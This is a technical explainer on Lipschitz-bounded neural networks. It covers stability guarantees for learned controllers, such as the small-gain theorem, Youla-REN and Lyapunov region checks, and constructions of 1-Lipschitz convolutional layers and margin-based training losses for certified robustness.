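Suppose the image changes by exactly 10 units of ℓ2 distance per metre. A policy that matches u = −0.7x needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.07 per unit of image distance. If its constant is exactly 0.07, a disturbance of 0.5 in the image changes the command by at most 0.035 and moves the vehicle by at most 0.035/0.5 = 0.07 metres. If fog halves the contrast, the image changes by only 5 units per metre. A policy that steers equally well in fog needs twice the Lipschitz constant, and the same image disturbance can then move the vehicle by up to 0.14 metres.

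Real images don't change at a constant rate either. Moving the 100-pixel-tall edge from the earlier example sideways by one pixel changes the image by a distance of 10. Moving it by 100 pixels changes 10,000 values, but the distance is only 100. If the state and the commands are also in pixels, the command must exceed 0.2 at the first offset and 20 at the second, so the minimum L rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The bound has to be large enough for the most distant state from which the vehicle should recover.

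### The small-gain theorem

The policies u = −0.7x and u = +0.7x have the same L, so a proof that uses only L has to work for both. The small-gain theorem gives a condition for such a proof by treating the loop as two parts, a plant that turns commands into states and a policy that turns states into commands. The gain of each part is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, whose size is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the loop is stable.

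The reason is again a geometric series. A disturbance is multiplied by at most the product p after one trip around the loop, by at most p² after two, and so on. If p is below 1, the original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1/(1 − p) times the original. Barbara and colleagues use the incremental version, which applies the same condition to the difference between any two signals, so the gains are Lipschitz bounds.

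The stable plant x′ = 0.5x + u has a gain of 2, because a constant command of 1 drives the state towards 2 and no other signal is amplified more. A Lipschitz bound L below 0.5 on the policy is therefore enough to guarantee a stable loop, even if the policy is nonlinear, badly trained or has the wrong sign.

The theorem cannot be applied to the plant x′ = 1.2x + u. A single command of 1, followed by zeros, produces the states 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, which grow without bound. The plant's gain is therefore infinite, and no positive L satisfies the condition. Tighter bounds on the network can't help, because the theorem requires a small L and stabilizing this plant takes an L above 0.2.

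The usual remedy is to stabilize the plant with a conventional base controller and let the network add a correction to its commands. With the base controller u = −0.7x, the loop becomes x′ = 0.5x + v, where v is the learned correction, and the theorem guarantees stability for any correction with L below 0.5. The slope of the total response to the state then lies between −1.2 and −0.2. Linear policies are stable for slopes between −2.2 and −0.2, so the theorem covers only half of the stable range.

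A different base controller recovers that half. With u = −1.2x, the loop becomes x′ = v and its gain is 1, so the correction may have any L below 1, which covers all slopes between −2.2 and −0.2. Few real plants allow such exact cancellation. Barbara and colleagues consider small-gain certificates for such learned corrections to be generally conservative, in that they reject many safe policies.

### Limits on each slope

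Some of this conservatism disappears if the proof also uses the sign of the policy's response. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, replace the single bound L with lower and upper limits on every partial derivative of the policy, which is how much each command changes per unit change in each measurement. In their example with two outputs, each output responds to only one input, with slopes between −0.1 and 0.6 for one and between −1 and 1 for the other. The Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't specify these separate ranges or which input each output responds to.

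The theorem covers plants that run in continuous time. Suppose the state x changes at the rate −x + u. A proof that uses only the policy's Lipschitz bound L needs L below 1, because the policy u = x would cancel the plant's own return to zero. If the policy's slope is known to lie between −10 and 0.5, the gap between any two trajectories shrinks at a rate of at least half its size, even though L may be as large as 10.

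With many states and commands, nobody can check this by hand. Jin and Lavaei turn the slope limits into a linear matrix inequality, a requirement that a matrix depending linearly on the unknowns has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. A standard solver searches for unknowns that satisfy it. If the solver finds them, the total energy of the state (its squared size added up over time) is at most γ² times the total energy of the disturbances added to the commands, for some finite γ.

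The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the linear part of the plant, that this part is stable without the policy, and that known constraints limit the remaining nonlinear part. If the plant is unstable, Jin and Lavaei first require a controller that stabilizes it. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so the network can keep learning while it controls the plant, provided its slopes stay within the limits. Jin and Lavaei enforce a Lipschitz limit during training by shrinking the weights of every layer whenever the network exceeds it.

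A measurement error of size ε has the same effect as a command disturbance of at most L · ε. If the plant starts at rest, the theorem therefore limits the root-mean-square deviation of the state to γ · L · ε. The root-mean-square value is an average over time, so the state may briefly deviate by more, and for a vehicle next to a concrete barrier the largest deviation matters more than the average.

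### Reacting only to surprises

Barbara and colleagues change the network's input instead of restricting the network further. Their controller contains an observer, a model of the plant that runs alongside it and predicts each measurement. The network receives only the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, which they call a surprise. This arrangement, called the Youla parameterization, comes from linear control theory.

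If the plant is linear and the model is exact, feeding the learned part only the surprise, the difference between the actual and predicted next state, removes the feedback through it. In the plant x′ = 1.2x + u, an extra command of 1 raises both the actual and the predicted next state by 1, so the surprise doesn't change. Only measurement errors and outside disturbances, such as a gust of wind, cause surprises. Stability therefore no longer depends on the product of gains, and any learned part that is stable by itself leaves the loop stable.

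For example, suppose the command is −0.7x plus 50 times the surprise. If the gusts move the state by at most 0.01 per step and the measurements are exact, the state deviates by at most 0.51/0.5 = 1.02, so control is poor but the loop is stable. If the factor of 50 multiplied the state instead, the rule would be x′ = 50.5x, which is unstable. The Lipschitz bound of the learned part still affects how far the state moves. If the observer predicts from the last reading, an error of up to ε in each reading can cause a surprise of up to 2.2ε, which this learned part turns into a command of up to 110ε.

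Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which has internal memory, as the learned part. A formula converts its freely trained parameters into weights that always make the network contracting and keep its Lipschitz constant within a chosen bound. They call the combination a Youla-REN. For linear plants, and for nonlinear plants whose state the controller measures exactly, they prove that every such learned part gives a contracting loop with a finite Lipschitz bound. They also prove the converse, that this structure can represent every controller that achieves such a loop.

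The result doesn't extend to nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances. One counterexample is the plant x′ = 0.5|x| + u + w with a constant disturbance w = 2 and a steep but stable learned part. Two runs from different starting states never converge to the same path. Because of the absolute value, the size of the prediction error depends on the predicted state, which the learned command influences. The command therefore affects later prediction errors, so there is again a feedback loop through the learned part.

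The guarantee in this case is weaker, namely that the state stays in a tube around the path it would follow without disturbances. The tube's width is proportional to the largest disturbance. The proof assumes that the base controller already makes the loop contracting, that the observer is also contracting and predicts exactly without disturbances, and that all the functions involved are sufficiently smooth.

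An inexact model also restores the feedback loop, so the small-gain condition applies again. Barbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a 10-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. They compared a learned part that receives the model's prediction errors with one that receives the raw measurements, and gave each the largest Lipschitz bound that their small-gain calculation allowed. The bounds were 1.7 for the first and 0.15 for the second, and the filter in front of the first network was 20 times larger in scale. The first version could therefore respond about 230 times as strongly, and it also performed far better.

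A learned part trained without any bound did well at most pole masses, but at low masses the pole fell once a run lasted longer than the training runs. A test only as long as the training runs would not have shown this failure.

### Proofs for a region of states

Motors have limited strength, so many loops are stable only if they start close enough to the target. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) proves stability for a region of starting states around the target. The proof uses a Lyapunov function v, which is similar to energy and is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The region contains every state where v is at most a constant c. If v decreases at every step from every state in the region except the target, then a trajectory that starts in the region stays there and converges to the target.

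Because there are infinitely many states, the method checks a grid of them and uses Lipschitz bounds to cover the states in between. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, where the distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates.

1. Between a grid point and a nearby state, the command changes by at most L · τ, so state and command together change by at most (1 + L) · τ.
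2. The next state changes by at most L_f times this amount, where L_f is a Lipschitz bound for the plant.
3. The value of v at the next state changes by at most L_v · L_f · (1 + L) · τ, where L_v is a Lipschitz bound for v. Its value at the current state changes by at most L_v · τ.

If v decreases at every grid point by more than the sum of these two changes, it decreases at every state in the region.

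In the running example, let v = x² for states between −1 and 1. Then L_v = 2, L_f = 1.2 and L = 0.7, so the required decrease is 6.08τ. At x = 0.1, v drops from 0.01 to 0.0025, a decrease of 0.0075, so τ has to be below 0.0012, which takes about 800 grid points. Closer to the target, the decrease is too small for any practical grid, and Berkenkamp and colleagues assume the initial policy is already known to be safe in a small region there.

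A loose Lipschitz bound makes this check require more computation. If the best available bound for the same policy were 7 instead of 0.7, the required decrease would be 21.2τ, and the grid would have to be 3.5 times as fine. With four state variables, that means about 150 times as many grid points. Even with the tight bound, a four-variable grid with 800 points per variable has about 4 × 10¹¹ points. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is a problem for the method, although the check doesn't have to run in real time.

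The plant model does not have to be exact. The method starts from an approximate model and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives a range of uncertainty, to estimate the model's errors from measurements. The decrease in v must be large enough to cover this uncertainty too, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. With more data, the uncertainty shrinks and the proven region can grow.

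Berkenkamp and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pendulum that a small network keeps upright. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements the proven region had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. They used narrower uncertainty ranges than the theorem requires. These narrower ranges hold with high probability at each state separately but not at all states at once.

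### What the theorems assume about the plant and the camera

*LipKernel* cites Berkenkamp and colleagues, and Jin and Lavaei, to support the claim that stability in learning-based control often requires a bounded network gain. That is accurate, but the bound is only one of several assumptions.

| Theorem | Knowledge of the plant | Measurements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Makdah and colleagues | None for training, but the plant's constants for computing the limit | Full state with bounded errors | State stays near the expert's path |
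| Jin and Lavaei | Stable linear part and constraints on the rest | Linear function of the state | Finite amplification of disturbance energy |
| Barbara and colleagues | Model for the observer and a stabilizing base controller | Known function of the state, plus noise | Contracting loop, or a tube around the undisturbed path |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Approximate model, Lyapunov function and safe initial policy | Full state | Convergence from a proven region, with high probability |

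Lipschitz methods aren't the only ones that need knowledge about the plant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main families of learning-based control in a table. It lists no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error with little prior knowledge of the plant. The families with stability guarantees use a model of the plant or assumptions about its structure.

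None of the four theorems explicitly covers a camera. The theorem by Barbara and colleagues comes closest, because its measurements can be any known, sufficiently smooth function of the state. If the measurement is an image, however, the observer has to predict every pixel, which requires a model of the scene as well as the vehicle. They also note that convolutions are difficult to build into a REN. Any other contracting network with a Lipschitz bound could replace the REN, so a bounded convolutional network is possible in principle, but their experiments use only a few measured numbers.

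Engineers can still apply these theorems to a camera-driven vehicle by using the convolutional network as a state estimator. Its output is the true state plus an error, as Al Makdah and colleagues assume for measurements. An image disturbance of 0.5 changes the earlier estimator's output by at most 5 centimetres. If the estimator's error on undisturbed images is at most 2 centimetres, the total measurement error is at most 7 centimetres, and in the loop x′ = 1.2x − 0.7x the vehicle deviates by at most 1.4 × 7 = 9.8 centimetres.

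The Lipschitz bound covers only 7 of these 9.8 centimetres. The other 2.8 depend on the assumed limit of 2 centimetres, which must hold at any position the vehicle may reach and in any light. Justifying that limit requires a separate model of perception errors.

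## Building convolutional layers that cannot amplify

The guarantees so far take the network's Lipschitz bound L as given. According to Brau and colleagues, the most common way to obtain one is to build the network entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never enlarge the distance between two inputs. The product bound is then 1 for any number of layers, and multiplying the network's output by L gives a bound of L. If the steering angle may change by at most 10 degrees per unit of distance between images, an engineer trains a 1-Lipschitz network and multiplies its output by 10.

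A Lipschitz bound of 1 is easy to reach by scaling down the weights in every layer, but the resulting network hardly responds to its input. The designs below differ mainly in how well they avoid this problem.

### Why the kernel's length is misleading

A dense layer connects every input to every output and stores its whole weight matrix, so its spectral norm can be computed directly from the stored weights. A convolutional layer stores only its kernel, but each input pixel contributes to several outputs, and these contributions can add up.

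The earlier kernel (1, −1) has a Euclidean length of √2, or about 1.41. A dense layer that applies these weights once to two pixels has a spectral norm of 1.41, but the convolution has a norm of 2. Dividing the kernel by its length would therefore leave a convolution that can still amplify its input by a factor of 1.41.

Dividing by 3 safely corrects for the overlap between 3×3 patches. Each pixel appears in at most nine patches, so the Euclidean norm of all the patches together is at most three times that of the image. The layer's spectral norm is therefore at most three times that of the kernel written as a matrix with one row per output channel. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, note that several earlier methods rely on bounds of this kind, which can be too conservative. For example, a kernel that copies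 only the centre pixel has a spectral norm of 1, but the bound gives 3. Dividing by 3 in each of ten such layers shrinks the signal by a factor of about 59,000.

Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, describe earlier bounds as either efficient but loose or accurate but slow to compute. They use the theory of Toeplitz matrices, whose entries are constant along each diagonal, to derive a tighter bound that is still easy to compute.

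### One small matrix per frequency

The earlier Fourier rule gives the exact spectral norm if the kernel wraps around at the image's edges. It works for the following reasons.

1. The transform writes each channel as a sum of wave patterns, one per frequency. With suitable scaling, it keeps the length of every image.
2. Shifting a wave only multiplies it by a complex number of magnitude 1. A convolution is a weighted sum of shifts, so it turns each wave into a multiple of the same wave.
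3. With c channels, each frequency has c amplitudes, and the layer multiplies them by a c×c matrix. Different frequencies never mix.
4. The layer's spectral norm is therefore the largest spectral norm among these small matrices. The layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when none of them exceeds 1.

The kernel (1, −1) has only one channel, so each matrix is a single number. For a row of four pixels, the numbers are as follows.

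| Pattern | Factor | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Wave with a period of four pixels (two frequencies) | 1 + i and 1 − i | 1.41 each |
| Alternating | 2 | 2 |

The root-mean-square of the four amplifications is √((0 + 2 + 4 + 2)/4) = 1.41, which is the kernel's length. The length of any single-channel kernel that fits inside the image equals its root-mean-square amplification over all frequencies, while its spectral norm is its largest amplification.

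For a 32×32 image with 64 channels, the Fourier transform reduces the full matrix, which has 65,536 rows and columns, to 1,024 matrices of size 64×64.

Wrapping the image around also lets the left edge of a road image affect the right edge. Padding with zeros avoids this, and it keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz if the kernel is 1-Lipschitz on a larger circular image, because adding zeros doesn't change a vector's length and cropping the margin afterwards can't increase it. However, Li and colleagues argue that a convolution with zero padding can be orthogonal only if its kernel covers a single pixel.

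### Penalties and rescaling

Parseval networks, an early design that Brau and colleagues describe, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F.

This is β/2 times the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, and it is zero only if WᵀW is the identity, which means that W preserves the length of every vector. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

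During training, the main loss also changes the weights, and there is time for only a few such steps after each update, so the layers end up only approximately orthogonal. If each of 30 layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the product of the norms is 1.81. For convolutions, the penalty is also no longer guaranteed to converge. The method takes little compute, but any certificate still has to use the layers' actual norms.

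Spectral normalization divides the kernel by the spectral norm of the whole convolution:

Φ(W) = W / ‖W‖₂.

Implementations usually estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose. If the estimate is exact, dividing by it gives the layer a spectral norm of 1, but the division shrinks all frequencies by the same factor. Halving the filter (1, −1) reduces the amplifications to 0, 0.71, 1 and 0.71, so only the alternating pattern keeps its length.

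Clipping is more selective because it lowers only the singular values above 1, setting them to 1. But the clipped matrices usually correspond to a kernel as large as the image, and cutting that kernel back to 3×3 changes the singular values again, so the method has to alternate between the two steps. Li and colleagues ran 50 iterations after every 100 training updates and consider the method intractable for large networks with provable bounds.

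AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, needs no iteration. For a dense layer with a free matrix θ, Brau and colleagues give the formula

Φ(θ) = θ · D^(−1/2), where Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ.

Each column of θ belongs to one input, and the entries of θᵀθ measure how much pairs of columns overlap. AOL divides column i by √Dᵢᵢ, where Dᵢᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of its overlaps with all columns, including itself. Since 2|yᵢyⱼ| is at most yᵢ² + yⱼ², the squared length of θy is at most Σᵢ Dᵢᵢyᵢ² for every vector y. For an input x, the rescaled layer computes θy with yᵢ = xᵢ/√Dᵢᵢ, so this bound equals the squared length of x and the layer cannot amplify its input.

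For a convolution, the sum also includes overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel. The kernel (1, −1) has an overlap of 2 with itself and −1 with each copy shifted one pixel to the left or right. The absolute values add up to 4, so AOL divides the kernel by √4 = 2, which is exactly right. For (1, 1, 1, −1), it divides by √8, which leaves a spectral norm of about 0.94 on a long row. AOL shrinks this kernel slightly more than necessary, but it guarantees a bound of 1 for every kernel, and the computation needed for the rescaling doesn't depend on the image size.

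### Gradient attenuation

Training computes the gradient of the loss layer by layer, from the output back to the input. A 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten this gradient but never lengthen it. If each of ten layers multiplies its length by 0.71, only about 1/32 of the original length reaches the first layer. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation and credit Anil, Lucas and Grosse with identifying it as the main obstacle to this kind of network.

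The finished network is also less sensitive than its bound allows. A classifier whose scores change at 1/32 of the permitted rate has small margins, but its certificates are still computed by dividing those margins by the full bound. A policy may respond too weakly to control its plant. For example, the earlier plant x′ = 1.2x + u needs a policy with a slope above 0.2. A policy with a bound of 0.7 could stabilize it, but not if the policy's actual slope is 0.7/32, or about 0.02.

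Li and colleagues compared the singular values of one convolutional layer before and after training. Spectral normalization pushed many of them to zero. When the singular values were clipped instead, most started near 0.5 and some rose towards 1. In an orthogonal layer, all the singular values stay at 1 throughout training, so the gradient keeps its length as it passes back through the layer.

### Orthogonal convolutions

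Making a dense matrix orthogonal is simple, but making a convolution orthogonal without enlarging its kernel takes a special construction. Li and colleagues propose one called block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP). It uses projectors, which are symmetric matrices P with P² = P. A projector keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest.

The basic kernel covers two neighbouring pixels and has the weights P and I − P. At every pixel, it leaves the part of the channel values that P selects in place and moves the rest over by one pixel. The two parts are perpendicular and neither changes in length, so the total length stays the same. If there are two channels and P selects the first, the layer moves only the second channel sideways.

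A 3×3 kernel takes three steps:

1. Turn a free matrix into an orthogonal matrix H, which serves as a 1×1 kernel.
2. Turn two more free matrices into projectors P and Q. Combine the kernel with a vertical pair (P, I − P) and a horizontal pair (Q, I − Q), which enlarges it to 2×2.
3. Repeat the second step with new projectors to reach 3×3.

The result is an ordinary kernel that is orthogonal as long as the projectors are exact. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) points out that errors in the projectors carry over to the kernel and that BCOP does not bound these errors. BCOP also represents only some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

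Another difficulty is that the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of separate pieces, and gradient descent stays in the piece where it starts. Li and colleagues prove that in one dimension, with kernel size K and n channels, there are 2(K − 1)n + 2 pieces, or 258 for a kernel of size 3 and 64 channels. The pieces are separate partly because the rank of a projector is a whole number and so cannot change gradually. BCOP fixes every rank at half the number of channels, which confines it to a single piece. With twice as many channels, that piece can reproduce every BCOP convolution of the original size, whatever its ranks, but this takes four times as many parameters.

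Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) instead uses the fact that the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal. A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A, and subtracting from any θ its transpose gives such a matrix. For a convolution, transposing swaps input and output channels and rotates the kernel by 180 degrees. The layer then computes

x + A⋆x + (A⋆A⋆x)/2 + (A⋆A⋆A⋆x)/6 + …,

where ⋆ stands for convolution.

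The full series preserves the length of every vector, but a computer has to stop after finitely many terms. In the 2×2 case with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the exponential is a rotation by one radian. Stopping the series after the square term stretches vectors by 12%, while stopping after the fifth-power term stretches them by about 0.1%. Each further term needs another convolution, even when the trained network runs, because SOC doesn't produce a small kernel to store.

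### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform makes a matrix orthogonal with a single inversion:

Cay(θ) = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ.

Suppose θ has the rows (3, 0.5) and (1, 7).

1. Subtracting the transpose gives A the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). The diagonal entries cancel.
2. I − A has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and I + A has the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
3. The inverse of I + A has the rows (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8).
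4. The product has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

The two columns of the product are perpendicular and have length 1, so the matrix is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Any other θ also gives a rotation, and training can change the four numbers freely. No θ gives a rotation by exactly 180 degrees, although very large entries come arbitrarily close.

The layer first applies a Fourier transform to both the image and the kernel. At each frequency, the transformed kernel is a small matrix with complex entries, so the layer applies the Cayley formula to it using the conjugate transpose instead of the ordinary transpose. It then multiplies the image's Fourier coefficients by the resulting matrices and transforms back. Because each of these matrices preserves the length of the vectors it multiplies, the whole layer preserves the length of its input.

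The orthogonality is exact apart from rounding, but training requires a separate matrix inversion for every frequency. After training, the computer can store the finished matrices and skip the inversions. The layer still has to work with frequencies because the equivalent kernel is as large as the image, so each layer needs one Fourier transform and one inverse transform. Brau and colleagues list other layers, such as LOT and BRO, that use the same procedure with different formulas for the small matrices.

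### Activations that keep the gradient

Orthogonal convolutions aren't enough if the layers between them shorten the gradient. Li and colleagues leave out batch normalization, which rescales the signal and may amplify it. To reduce resolution, they turn each 2×2 block of pixels into four channels at one position, which rearranges the values without losing any.

The ReLU is a bigger problem because it has a slope of zero for negative inputs. Brau and colleagues report a result by Anil and colleagues that a stack of norm-constrained layers with ReLUs can't represent the absolute value |x| while preserving the gradient's length. The reason is short:

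1. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. If no layer amplifies, a small change in x must therefore keep its full length through every layer.
2. Every ReLU that receives part of this change must be on, since one that is off would delete its part.
3. This has to hold both for positive and for negative x. The active ReLUs then act as if they weren't there, and the network has the same slope on both sides of zero.

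But |x| has opposite slopes on the two sides. The usual construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), satisfies the bound only if each of its two linear layers is scaled by 1/√2, which reduces the output to |x|/2.

GroupSort replaces the ReLU with an activation that divides the channels into small groups and sorts the values within each group in descending order. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's norm. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly without any layer having a spectral norm above 1. The first layer computes (x, −x)/√2, GroupSort turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2.

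### Residual layers

A residual layer adds a correction to its own input. For an ordinary residual layer x + F(x), the general bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of F, which exceeds 1 for any useful correction. The convex potential layer (CPL) avoids this by subtracting a correction of a special form:

x − (2/‖θ‖₂²) · θᵀ · ReLU(θx + b).

When the input changes, the ReLU multiplies each entry of the change in θx by some number between 0 and 1. Let G be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. The change in the output is then the change in the input multiplied by the matrix I − (2/‖θ‖₂²) · θᵀGθ. The eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix θᵀGθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖₂², so the eigenvalues of the full matrix lie between −1 and 1, and the layer can't amplify the change.

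This form also avoids the problem with the absolute value. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The ReLU still sets negative inputs to zero, but the direct path carries them through.

In the convolutional version, θ and θᵀ are convolutions, so each layer needs two of them, plus an estimate of the spectral norm during training. The layer called SLL replaces that estimate by the overlap sums from AOL:

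x − 2θ · D⁻¹ · ReLU(θᵀx + b).

It is 1-Lipschitz for any θ without power iteration. Neither CPL nor SLL is exactly orthogonal, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

All these designs give each layer its own bound of 1. The Sandwich and LipKernel layers in the next section use conditions that link neighbouring layers.

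### Shifts instead of kernels

Hu and colleagues remove the kernels. They start by observing that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. In one dimension, a kernel that preserves all lengths must have zero inner product with shifted copies of itself. But if it has several nonzero weights, shifting it until its first nonzero weight lines up with its last gives an inner product equal to the product of those two weights, which isn't zero.

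The argument requires a kernel that is small compared with the image, as is normal in practice, but the theorem in *LipNeXt* doesn't state this condition. On a circular row of four pixels, for example, the kernel ½(1, 1, 1, −1) also preserves the norm of every input.

A LipNeXt block therefore combines shifts with orthogonal mixing of the channels:

1. Add a learned number to each pixel position, the same for all channels, to mark where in the image the pixel lies.
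2. Multiply the channel values at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel upwards, and another sixteenth each downwards, to the left and to the right. The remaining three quarters stay in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, add an offset, and replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

No step increases distances, and each preserves the gradient's length. Rotating each pair of channels by 45 degrees, replacing one of the two channels with its absolute value, and rotating back gives exactly the larger and smaller values of the original pair, as GroupSort does.

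Together, R, the shifts and Rᵀ form a convolution with a plus-shaped kernel whose five weight matrices are projectors that sum to the identity. The block thus closely resembles BCOP's basic kernel, but training only has to keep square matrices orthogonal. Brau and colleagues know of no method that moves a general convolution kernel directly along the set of orthogonal convolutions.

A square orthogonal matrix stays orthogonal during training if each step multiplies it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. When the step is small enough, Hu and colleagues use only the first three terms of the exponential series, and the result deviates from orthogonality by less than one part in a million. To stop these errors from accumulating, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

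The shifts are essential because nothing else in the block moves information between pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the network classified 85.0% of the images correctly with the shifts and 62.2% without them. Shifting all the channels instead of a quarter of them lowered accuracy to 79.0%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where things were in the image. That would be an even bigger problem for a state estimator, which has to work out a position.

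### What bounded networks can represent

A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 cannot match a function that changes faster than the bound allows, so a design's expressivity should be judged by whether it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, shows that networks with one hidden layer can do this if the bound applies only to the network as a whole. In principle, then, any further loss of expressivity comes from how the designer enforces the bound. Eckstein describes this set of networks as idealized, since in practice people have to use penalties or restrict the weights.

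For networks that bound every layer, the main tool is a theorem by Anil and colleagues, the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It applies to a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with two properties:

- For any two functions in the family, the function that takes the larger of their values at every point is also in the family, and so is the one that takes the smaller.
- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family takes those values there.

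Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. Their proof uses the fact that GroupSort computes maxima and minima directly. Brau and colleagues caution that the result measures distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, so it doesn't immediately carry over to the ℓ2 distance used in the certificates.

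*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves a corresponding result for ℓ2 distance and residual layers with ReLUs. The key step is showing that one such layer can sort two numbers. A CPL layer with b = 0 and the single row θ = (−1, 1)/√2 swaps them if the second is larger and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Residual ReLU networks can therefore compute the pointwise maximum and minimum of two functions, as GroupSort networks can.

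Brau and colleagues take this theorem as evidence that the residual term in CPL and SLL is sufficient for expressivity, which is more than the theorem shows. The theorem leaves the first linear layer unconstrained and requires only that the finished network be 1-Lipschitz, whereas networks of this type normally limit the norm of the first layer to 1. Murari and colleagues state that their theory doesn't show that networks with this limit can approximate everything.

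Their second theorem covers a new design that has explicit limits on every layer and places constrained linear maps between the residual layers. It needs only d + 3 channels for an input with d values, or 7,059 for an 84×84 greyscale image. Most of these channels carry a copy of the input, from which the network computes one linear function after another while tracking the largest and smallest values. Neither theorem gives an upper limit on the number of layers needed or deals with convolutions, so an engineer can't use them to work out how large a practical network has to be.

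Both theorems that guarantee a 1-Lipschitz network apply only to a single output, so they cover a policy that only steers but not one that also sets the throttle. Brau and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, the case of several outputs is open. Murari and colleagues show that residual networks can approximate functions with several outputs, but these networks may exceed the Lipschitz bound of 1, and they leave enforcing the bound to future work.

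A simple workaround is to use a separate scalar network for each command. If each of two networks has a bound of 1, the pair has a bound of √2, since the squared changes add. The policy can then approximate any 1-Lipschitz pair of commands, but its certified bound is up to 41% looser than the ideal one. With m commands, the bound is √m.

### Training for large margins

A small L doesn't guarantee a large certified radius, because the radius also depends on the margin. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins may have certified radii close to zero. A suitable loss function trains the network to use its limited slope to separate the classes.

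The simplest is the hinge loss. For a desired radius ε and margin M, measured from the correct class's score to the best of the others, it is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M).

The loss is positive until the network certifies the correct answer at radius ε, then zero. With L = 1, Li and colleagues trained for a margin of 2.12 on handwritten digits (a radius of 1.5) and 0.7071 on CIFAR-10 (a radius of 0.5). They tested at radii of 1.58 and 36/255 (about 0.14), so the training radius on CIFAR-10 was about 3.5 times the test radius.

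Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero, but it barely changes with the margin once the correct class is far enough ahead. How far is enough depends on an offset m, which is subtracted from the correct class's score during training, as in the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, and on a temperature t, which divides all the scores.

With two classes, the loss pushes up the margin M with strength 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)), where m is the offset and t is the temperature. If M is 0.3 and there is no offset, the strength at t = 1 is 0.43, close to the 0.5 for an image with zero margin. At t = 0.1 it is 0.05, so training does little to increase the margin further. An offset of 0.3 would raise the strength back to 0.5. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

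Raising L has the same effect as lowering the temperature. A network with L = 32 multiplies the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by 32, which is the same as dividing them by t = 1/32. This helps explain why the L = 32 network was more accurate in the comparison by Chiron and colleagues. The reduction in loss from larger margins became negligible much sooner, so training could improve accuracy on difficult images instead.

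GloRo adds an artificial class to the network's output. The artificial class's score is the second-highest original score plus √2 · L · ε, so it is the highest score exactly when the network's answer can't be certified at radius ε. For the earlier scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.4 with L = 1, the artificial class scores 1.87 at ε = 0.4, so the answer is certified. At ε = 0.5 it scores 2.01, so the answer is not certified. Ordinary training on the enlarged set of classes improves accuracy and certificates together.

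Later losses focus more on small margins. EMMA adapts the offsets to each image's current runner-up class, so that training enlarges the distance to that class. Hu and colleagues use it for LipNeXt, and for their largest tests they set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Another method, logit annealing, puts less weight on images whose margins are already large.

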